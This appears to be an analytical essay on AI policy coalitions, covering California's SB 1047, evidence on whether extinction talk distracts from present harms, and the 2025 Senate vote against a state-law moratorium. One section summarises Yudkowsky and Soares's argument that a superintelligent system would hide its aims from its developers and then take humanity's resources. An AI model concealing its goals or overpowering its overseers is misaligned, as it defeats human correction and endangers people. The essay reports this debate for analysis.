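In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold no model then on sale had reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who failed to comply, and it protected whistleblowers. It included a fair number of the measures on the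 Future of Life Institute's 2023 list, but not the pause.

| Group | Position | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Nearly all for; the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it | The largest models may soon help people make weapons or attack infrastructure |
| Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell | For | It was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation |
| Actors | For; more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a letter, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote its own | AI threatened everyone, and not only artists |
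| Other unions | Less prominent; the Teamsters concentrated on a bill to keep human drivers in self-driving trucks | Their members' jobs were the nearer concern |
| Women's and civil rights groups | The National Organization for Women for; the large civil rights organisations hardly visible | Software that discriminates was the subject of a different bill, AB 2930 |
| AI ethics researchers | Mostly stayed away | Few gave reasons |
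| Companies and investors | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz against; Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; Musk for | Opponents said it would drive out talent, deter developers from publishing models, and belonged in federal law |

The other two sponsors make the alliance look broader than a group of safety organisations. Economic Security California Action campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have let software help decide who stayed in jail before trial. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute on both present and future harms, an example of what Benford and Snow call frame bridging. The actors also came to the alliance through a present harm, having gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of their faces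 and voices.

The ethics researchers' absence is not hard to understand. The bill did nothing about training data, the workers who label it, or discrimination, which were the main points of the 2023 reply, and one of its sponsors was an offshoot of the organisation behind the extinction statement. Staying away was a judgement about remedy that followed from a diagnosis, as framing theory would predict. (Some people who might have been sympathetic objected on other grounds. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face were concerned about developers who publish their models for anyone to use.)

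Both chambers passed the bill in late August by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

Some of this language came from the dispute among AI critics. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, had complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Shortly before he vetoed the bill, Newsom also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Lofgren's argument resembled that of AI ethics researchers, but she was using it to stop a bill that the companies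 in her region opposed.

Industry opposition explains Newsom's veto better than the ethics researchers' absence does, since the bill passed the legislature without them. Bills about present harms also failed that summer when business fought them. AB 2930, which would have made companies check automated decisions for bias, died without a final vote, and in the month of the veto Newsom also rejected the Teamsters' bill on self-driving trucks. He signed 17 other AI bills, including two on digital copies of performers that the actors' union wanted, but these mostly required little of the companies that build the largest models. These are only a few cases, and nobody outside the governor's office knows why he vetoed the bill.

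In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The bill still focused on catastrophe, but Wiener had dropped the compulsory audits and the broad liability for harm, and Anthropic endorsed it.

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although it applied only to models costing more than $100 million. This counts against the suspicion that the extinction statement was a bid for regulation that would shut out smaller rivals, since companies with that plan should have welcomed the law. Their opposition fits a simpler version of the skeptics' charge, that executives liked warning about extinction as long as the warning didn't commit them to anything.

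## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

When Lofgren and Newsom contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, they used an argument that critics of the industry had made for years. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources from its real effects. In June 2023 the journal's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges risk, tries to answer them.

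Critics made the claim again in 2026. Ball titled a September column *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, The Intercept made a similar argument, and Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's existing harms worse. Executives have used the argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, complained in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems.

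"Attention" can mean what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what funders support or what lawmakers spend their time on, and the evidence is different for each. Calling talk of extinction a distraction also assumes that extinction matters less than present harms. If AI might kill everyone, trying to prevent that is worthwhile even when another cause loses out, so evidence that attention has shifted doesn't show that it shifted to the wrong place.

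### What people worry about

The main evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

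In each experiment, one group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, along with the opening lines of each story. A second group read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing style.

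In February they asked only whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. They then decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved people's answers compared with the control group.

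| Question | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause an existential catastrophe? | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Same question | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (could be chance) |
| Can AI cause immediate harms? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Same question | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Are immediate harms likely within ten years? | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
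| How significant would immediate harms be? | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some will succeed by luck, so the table corrects for the number of tests when judging whether a result could be due to chance. The extinction headlines reliably made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not reliably make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in February they made people think AI more capable of causing those too.

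The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. But that experiment had no British participants, so it repeated only the American half of the May one. The article's title makes a stronger claim than these results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is about right. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

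People in the June experiment were already more worried about present harms. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. The participants came from a paid online panel and were balanced for sex and ideology, but they were not a random sample of either country. A more basic problem is that ratings can all go up together. Someone can rate job losses and extinction nine out of ten each and still write to their representative about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks and offered some a petition to sign, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

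Apart from the June experiment, which partly repeated the earlier two, there has been little replication. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a longer exposure, a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, but its survey was about existential risk and can't show whether concern about other issues fell.

The best-known reply came from a former supporter of the distraction claim. In May 2023 Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, had argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When the Zurich article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it a good opportunity to admit having been wrong about distraction. (Narayanan had changed position more than a year earlier, for other reasons.)

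The simplest version of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias and jobs, is close to refuted. Nobody has tested whether years of such stories change which problem people would act on first. Which messages bring people into a campaign is a separate question, and there Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) favour messages about nearby harms.

### What journalists cover

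Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher discussed in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, has documented journalism that puts claims about extinction first, but such stories are a small part of the total. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI. The model then sorted the effects into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

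About half the articles (50.6%) covered harm to society, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people. Another 32.9% covered legal harms and rights violations, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% and environmental damage in 1.86%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental damage less often.

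These figures are rough, because the model put about 15% of 1,060 hand-labelled effects in a plainly wrong category and the researchers had to leave out most articles behind paywalls. The figures are also averages over a period that starts before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show whether one subject pushed out another. Environmental damage looks neglected, but the reasons may have nothing to do with extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team's follow-up on six countries, used a different list of risks, in which a combined category of environmental and economic harm came top.

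Studies comparing coverage before and after ChatGPT come closer to testing this. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, had three academics read 74 opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, the last from October 2023. From 2022 the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks. Sweden is a good place to look for displacement because Max Tegmark, the Swedish physicist behind the pause letter, often appears in its media. But the sample is very small and ends seven months after the letter.

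*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that journalists wrote more often of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which. This points to a different problem from the one critics describe. Readers of such stories can't tell whether the risk is biased software or the end of the world. Vague alarm could weaken a campaign about a particular harm even if no extinction story replaces it, though no study has measured this effect.

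Search data give a similar picture for 2023. At the end of that year, an AI governance analyst who admitted to being closer to the safety camp found that Google searches for most leading AI ethics researchers and organisations were about as common after the spring's extinction headlines as before, or more common. The analyst then estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in other subjects, allowing for interest in AI generally. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates hold only if nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. People also search for copyright for many reasons besides AI.

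Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time, perhaps because reporters writing about extinction wanted someone who disagreed.

The evidence therefore contradicts the idea that extinction dominates news coverage, and gives no sign that extinction stories displaced others up to 2024. A more recent study, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), finds that three leading American newspapers emphasise everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. But the large counts of coverage stop at October 2024, well before the extinction stories of September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before those stories. This shows that the worries about present harms came first, but not what happened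 to them afterwards.

### Where the money goes

Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They argue that spending on AI safety research puts superintelligence above democratic government, the environment and holding companies to account. They cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a 2023 total that has since grown, along with OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman AI and the British government's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

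The funding imbalance is real. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two. Groups with hundreds of times as much money can hire more people and meet more officials.

But a large grant to one cause takes money from another only if the donor would otherwise have given it there. Müller and Spielkamp's own account of how these donors think makes that doubtful. They say longtermists multiply even a tiny chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, so that it outweighs any harm limited to the present. A donor who reasons like that and gives up on AI will look for another threat to future generations, probably pandemics, rather than fund work on biased hiring software. Open Philanthropy also made its first large AI grants years before the extinction warnings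 of spring 2023, so those warnings can't have caused them.

Foundations that already supported work on present harms did not obviously pull back. Ford's 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was $570,000 over five years, and its 2023 grant was worth nearly four times as much a year. On 1 November 2023, the day a British summit on AI's most serious risks opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. They gave no timetable, and foundations take months to decide on grants, so these decisions may partly reflect plans made before the alarm about extinction. The alarm may also have brought money to work on both extinction risk and present harms.

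Displacement is more plausible where one budget pays for work on both extinction and present harms. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that research on extinction takes so much of the money for alignment that nearer dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, get too little. A government department that pays for tests of dangerous abilities may also have less for the regulators who handle discrimination complaints. Either could be true, but Müller and Spielkamp give no figures for what the neglected work lost. A funder's records could settle the question if they showed that it cut a present-harms programme to pay for a safety one.

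Some critics make a less direct argument, that extinction warnings attract investment and that the investment causes harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment could have made people worry more about extinction rather than the other way around. Even if the warnings did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money made present harms harder to deal with. The evidence therefore supports the claim that safety has far more money than ethics, but the claim that safety took this money from ethics remains untested.

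### How lawmakers spend their time

The best evidence for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms comes from Britain. In March 2023 the government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that ministers then changed their approach in response to a perceived crisis and to arguments that presented AI as a threat to humanity. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophe or loss of control, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

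Talk of extinction can change what a government works on. It is harder to show that present harms received less attention as a result, though a House of Lords committee feared they might. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophe.

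The later history of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up at the time of the summit, is ambiguous because some present harms left its remit while others became more prominent. It originally covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

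The timing counts against blaming talk of extinction for the removal of bias from the institute's remit. Bias was included when alarm about extinction was at its height and was removed after the alarm had faded, when ministers wanted economic growth and good relations with the Trump administration. But the institute kept working on loss of control, and launched the Alignment Project that July. A supporter of the distraction claim could argue that the alarm of 2023 produced an institution that could drop bias and keep alignment when politics changed. That is a reasonable reading, though the same politics might have removed bias from any new body.

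The American evidence suggests that talk of extinction has not drawn attention from present harms. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Later that month President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, although introducing a bill takes little effort. Narayanan later cited the executive order as an early case of the ethics and safety coalitions helping each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Both coalitions lost out when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

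Brian Chen, policy director at the research organisation Data & Society, thought the influence was subtler. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), he noted that Vice President Kamala Harris named current harms in a speech at the time of the summit but still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". If Chen is right, counting how often officials mention bias would miss what changed. Müller and Spielkamp point out that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This access shows how the safety movement could influence the agenda, but not what the agenda would otherwise have included.

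Gilardi has never claimed that the Zurich experiments settle this question. In an article that the Hertie School summarised in October 2024, Gilardi and four co-authors warned that dominant stories about AI can skew policy and research priorities away from less publicised concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published after the experiments, takes the same position. It accepts that they are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms already documented. The evidence partly supports the claim about lawmakers, since talk of extinction changed Britain's agenda, but nobody has identified a measure on present harms that failed because of it.

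### Does "it's all hype" lower concern?

Critics rarely ask whether their own message has a downside. Someone who hears that AI is a fraud might conclude there is little to worry about and care less about regulating it. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The optimistic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment described AI's benefits, which is nearly the opposite of calling it useless.

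The survey *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who fear AI may become uncontrollable are also more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation. These worries may be linked, so an argument that reduces one could reduce the others. But this is only a correlation, and anxious or distrustful people may worry more about everything. In that case, changing their minds about superintelligence would not change their other worries.

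Whether talk of extinction draws attention from a present harm probably depends on whether the harm comes from AI failing or from AI working. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready. Readers who learn that a diagnostic program is unreliable have more reason to worry about the hospital that uses it, but if they are convinced that chatbots can't do much, they have less reason to fear losing a job to one.

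A test would need to measure concern about each harm on its own. Researchers could show one group articles that debunk companies' claims, then ask about wrong diagnoses and lost jobs separately. The immediate harms in the Zurich study included both bias and unemployment, and an average across such different harms could stay the same if concern about one rose while concern about the other fell.

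## Opposed books and a shared vote, 2025

In May 2025, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which makes the case against AI hype for general readers. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. Between the two publications, in the early hours of 1 July, people on both sides of the argument helped defeat the same clause of a budget bill.

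### The skeptics' case

In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, Bender and Hanna call the chatbot a "parlor trick". They argue that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text, as Bender had argued in the stochastic parrots paper, and that companies profit from the mistake. They think AI will make people's jobs worse but won't take them. Their example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a bad script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite.

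This is a good account of how weak software can hurt people, since the software only has to be good enough to justify a pay cut. But the account depends on the software staying weak. A studio whose chatbot wrote usable scripts would have no reason to rehire the writer at any wage.

Bender and Hanna are just as dismissive of people who fear extinction. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, summarised their view by calling AI's boosters and "doomers" "flip sides of the same coin". Both groups do expect AI to become enormously powerful, which skeptics think is wrong. But they want opposite things. An investor who expects AI to cure diseases wants fewer rules, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the research. The two groups also took different sides when Congress debated whether states could regulate AI, which is hard to explain if they were promoting the same product.

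Bender was as critical as before in May 2026, when UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her describing a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The attack on Hugging Face has since provided evidence for at least one such claim.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focused more on corporate power than on hype. In *Artificial Power*, Kate Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the promise of artificial general intelligence has become "the argument to end all other arguments". They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by saying that people would never coordinate well enough to solve climate change anyway. They think extinction warnings also help the industry, by encouraging talk of an arms race with China and reducing the policy debate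 to whether AI should go faster or slower. They offer little evidence that the warnings had these effects.

Their evidence on capability is out of date. They cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Models have improved very quickly since then, and companies have not relied on scale alone, so the survey is weak evidence of where the improvement will stop.

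Brennan and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the survey. They say the industry's plans would leave people poorer and less free "whether or not the technology even works well". An Amazon warehouse that times its workers to the minute is oppressive when its software makes mistakes, and possibly more oppressive when the software is accurate. They also criticise their own side for talking about bias in technical terms that mean little to most people. They would rather campaign on data centres, and on companies that use personal data to set prices and wages.

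Other skeptics based their argument on the financial bubble. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, dismisses the extinction thesis as an "ideological distraction", partly because trillions of dollars of speculative investment had inflated it. But investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on railways in the 1840s.

### A middle view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected both pictures in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan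 and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan says the big effects will take "decades".

This view is a forecast about adoption, so fast progress in the laboratory weakens it less than it weakens the skeptics' view. It is weakest on systems that can act without anyone adopting them. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need Hugging Face to reorganise its work before they could act.

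On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing accidents and attacks whoever builds the model, for example by fixing vulnerable software. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They also think that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their argument does not count against laws on harms that AI already causes, and Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that it does not extend to deepfakes, lost jobs or pollution.

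### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, begin their argument with how companies build AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, without knowing what the numbers mean. Training can reward good behaviour, but they argue that it doesn't determine what the system will end up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them with a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners.

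They then argue that a system far more intelligent than people, with aims even slightly foreign to ours, would take the resources we live on and would win any fight over them. Nor would anyone get a second attempt. The first real test of whether engineers had succeeded would come when the system was already strong enough to defeat them. (Parnas had said much the same of missile defence.)

The argument depends heavily on the gap between the systems that engineers can safely test and the one that could defeat them. Critics who expect progress in many small steps think developers will catch and correct strange aims along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to be a threat would also be clever enough to hide its aims. If they are right, small steps give less protection than they seem to.

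These writers want very different things from governments:

| Who | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Pass rules that stop institutions using AI on people; they also put faith in union contracts, personal refusal and ridicule |
| Brennan and colleagues | Ban particular uses, including emotion detection, wages set from surveillance data and the denial of health insurance claims; require independent testing and disclosure of training data |
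| Narayanan and Kapoor | Invest in resilience, help useful AI to spread, and avoid restricting who may have powerful models |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Agree a treaty that halts the research and puts advanced chips under international monitoring, perhaps for anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and enforce it with military force if necessary |

The skeptics and the pessimists overlap on testing. Brennan and colleagues want outsiders to examine models throughout their development, and want general-purpose models kept out of power grids, weapons and nuclear plants until they pass the usual engineering safety tests. People who fear losing control of AI could support all of that. Teri Olle of the Economic Security Project, whose Californian sister organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, was among those who contributed or gave feedback to AI Now. The two groups don't agree on the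 treaty, because skeptics see nothing for it to prevent.

### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Nolan (2025) reported the same day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would not have affected any product then on sale, whereas the 2023 pause letter would have stopped the next round of models.

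Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. So did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, though he was among the skeptics about AI's economic value, having estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The best-known AI ethics researchers were not among the names the institute publicised.

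Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, says that he offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies and that none of them signed either. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 extinction statement. Some of their employees signed the new one, and one person at a leading company told Tegmark that only fear for his career had stopped him. Tegmark concluded that the AI safety community had divided into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who don't want the race. Bender and Hanna's coin metaphor fits the first group fairly well but doesn't fit Tegmark.

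The main objection was that nobody had said how the ban would work. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, who signed the statement, recounts an argument with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Ball thought only a global body with enormous power could enforce the ban, and that such a body might be worse than the danger. Tegmark answered that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to police.

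Ball had a point, and the signatories did not agree on what they had signed. Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement was vague enough for both Rice and Bannon to sign, though they would probably have struggled to agree on a treaty. The institute also read too much into its own poll, which found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can dislike the status quo for other reasons, or have no opinion.

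### Ninety-nine to one

The fight over state laws had begun in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority only if everything in it affects federal money. Senator Ted Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to leave their AI laws unenforced to receive any of $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

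Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the provision as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also backed it. They argued that companies could not keep up with 50 sets of rules. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed.

The bill's managers could lose only a few Republicans, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the doubters. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) notes that the clause could have halted enforcement of her state's laws on deepfakes and AI in schools. On the last weekend of June, Cruz offered her a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness.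 But exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents thought this would let companies challenge almost anything. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

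Within a day Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so at about half past four in the morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

The margin overstates the opposition. Even Cruz, who had championed the clause, voted to delete it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause was probably lost, and its supporters had no reason to go on record for it and hold up the rest of Trump's bill. The handful of Republicans who would not vote for the moratorium mattered more than the margin, and pressure from very different directions had helped keep them opposed.

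### Who fought the moratorium

Safety groups fought the moratorium because the laws they wanted were advancing only in the states, where California's SB 53 and a similar bill in New York were pending. Encode, the youth organisation behind SB 1047, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington lobbying group, both campaigned against it. Amodei also opposed it in The New York Times, calling ten years too blunt an instrument when AI was changing so fast. He wanted a national rule requiring companies to publish their safety practices.

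Critics focused on AI's present harms argued that Congress would remove protections and put nothing in their place. Amba Kak of AI Now testified against the clause in the House. In *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the privacy group EPIC thanked the senators for letting states protect their citizens. Unions including the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, wanted to keep state rules on automated management and self-driving trucks.

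Child protection groups probably had the most persuasive argument for wavering Republicans. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, warned that the clause would block laws on chatbots that form relationships with teenagers. Democratic senator Edward Markey said after the vote that Congress would not "sell out our kids" to enrich technology billionaires.

Conservatives could agree with Markey and also object on states' rights grounds. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published polling against it. Bannon attacked it on his programme, and his ally Mike Davis, a lawyer, called it an amnesty for AI companies.

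These groups coordinated to some extent, mostly with similar groups. In May, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress gathered 141 organisations behind one letter, including civil rights groups, university centres and technology workers' unions. Governors and attorneys general also wrote letters. Cantwell and Blackburn provided the formal link between the parties. But the public record shows several parallel campaigns without a common leadership, and nobody had to share a platform with someone whose view of AI they despised. That June, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement*, by a writer from Social Change Lab, described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized", and Congress then gave the groups a common threat and a deadline.

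### A demand that assumed nothing about AI

The groups could agree because the question was who may make rules, which left open what the rules should be. A skeptic who wants Illinois to restrict software that misjudges job applicants needs the state to keep its power to make such rules, and so does someone who wants California to make companies plan for catastrophe. Neither has to concede anything about how capable AI is. SB 1047 required more agreement, because its supporters had to accept that the largest models were the ones to worry about.

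The companies' allies tried to win over part of the opposition. Cruz's compromise would have protected laws on children and performers but not laws on catastrophic risk. It failed partly because the people it was meant to satisfy did not trust the exemption. A better-drafted offer might have split the opposition.

In November the moratorium's supporters tried to revive it by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Justen reports that more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against the ban, and it failed again. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the outcome would depend mostly on the courts, and Bannon called the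 order "entirely unenforceable".

In the order, Trump singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms for criticism, but told his advisers to leave state protections for children alone in the federal law they were to propose. Critics of biased software and critics of chatbots for teenagers had been on the same side in July, but now only the critics of biased software had something to lose.

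### Blocking a bill and writing one

Sceptics of the coalition can fairly say that blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, which requires agreement on its scope, its penalties and who enforces it. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, who studied American abortion-rights groups, argued in 1986 that coalitions form most readily against an exceptional threat and run into trouble once it has passed. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass a law on children's online safety before it restricted the states. Cantwell wanted a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", which Yudkowsky would see as bringing human extinction closer. The coalition was also of little use against the executive order, which did not need a vote.

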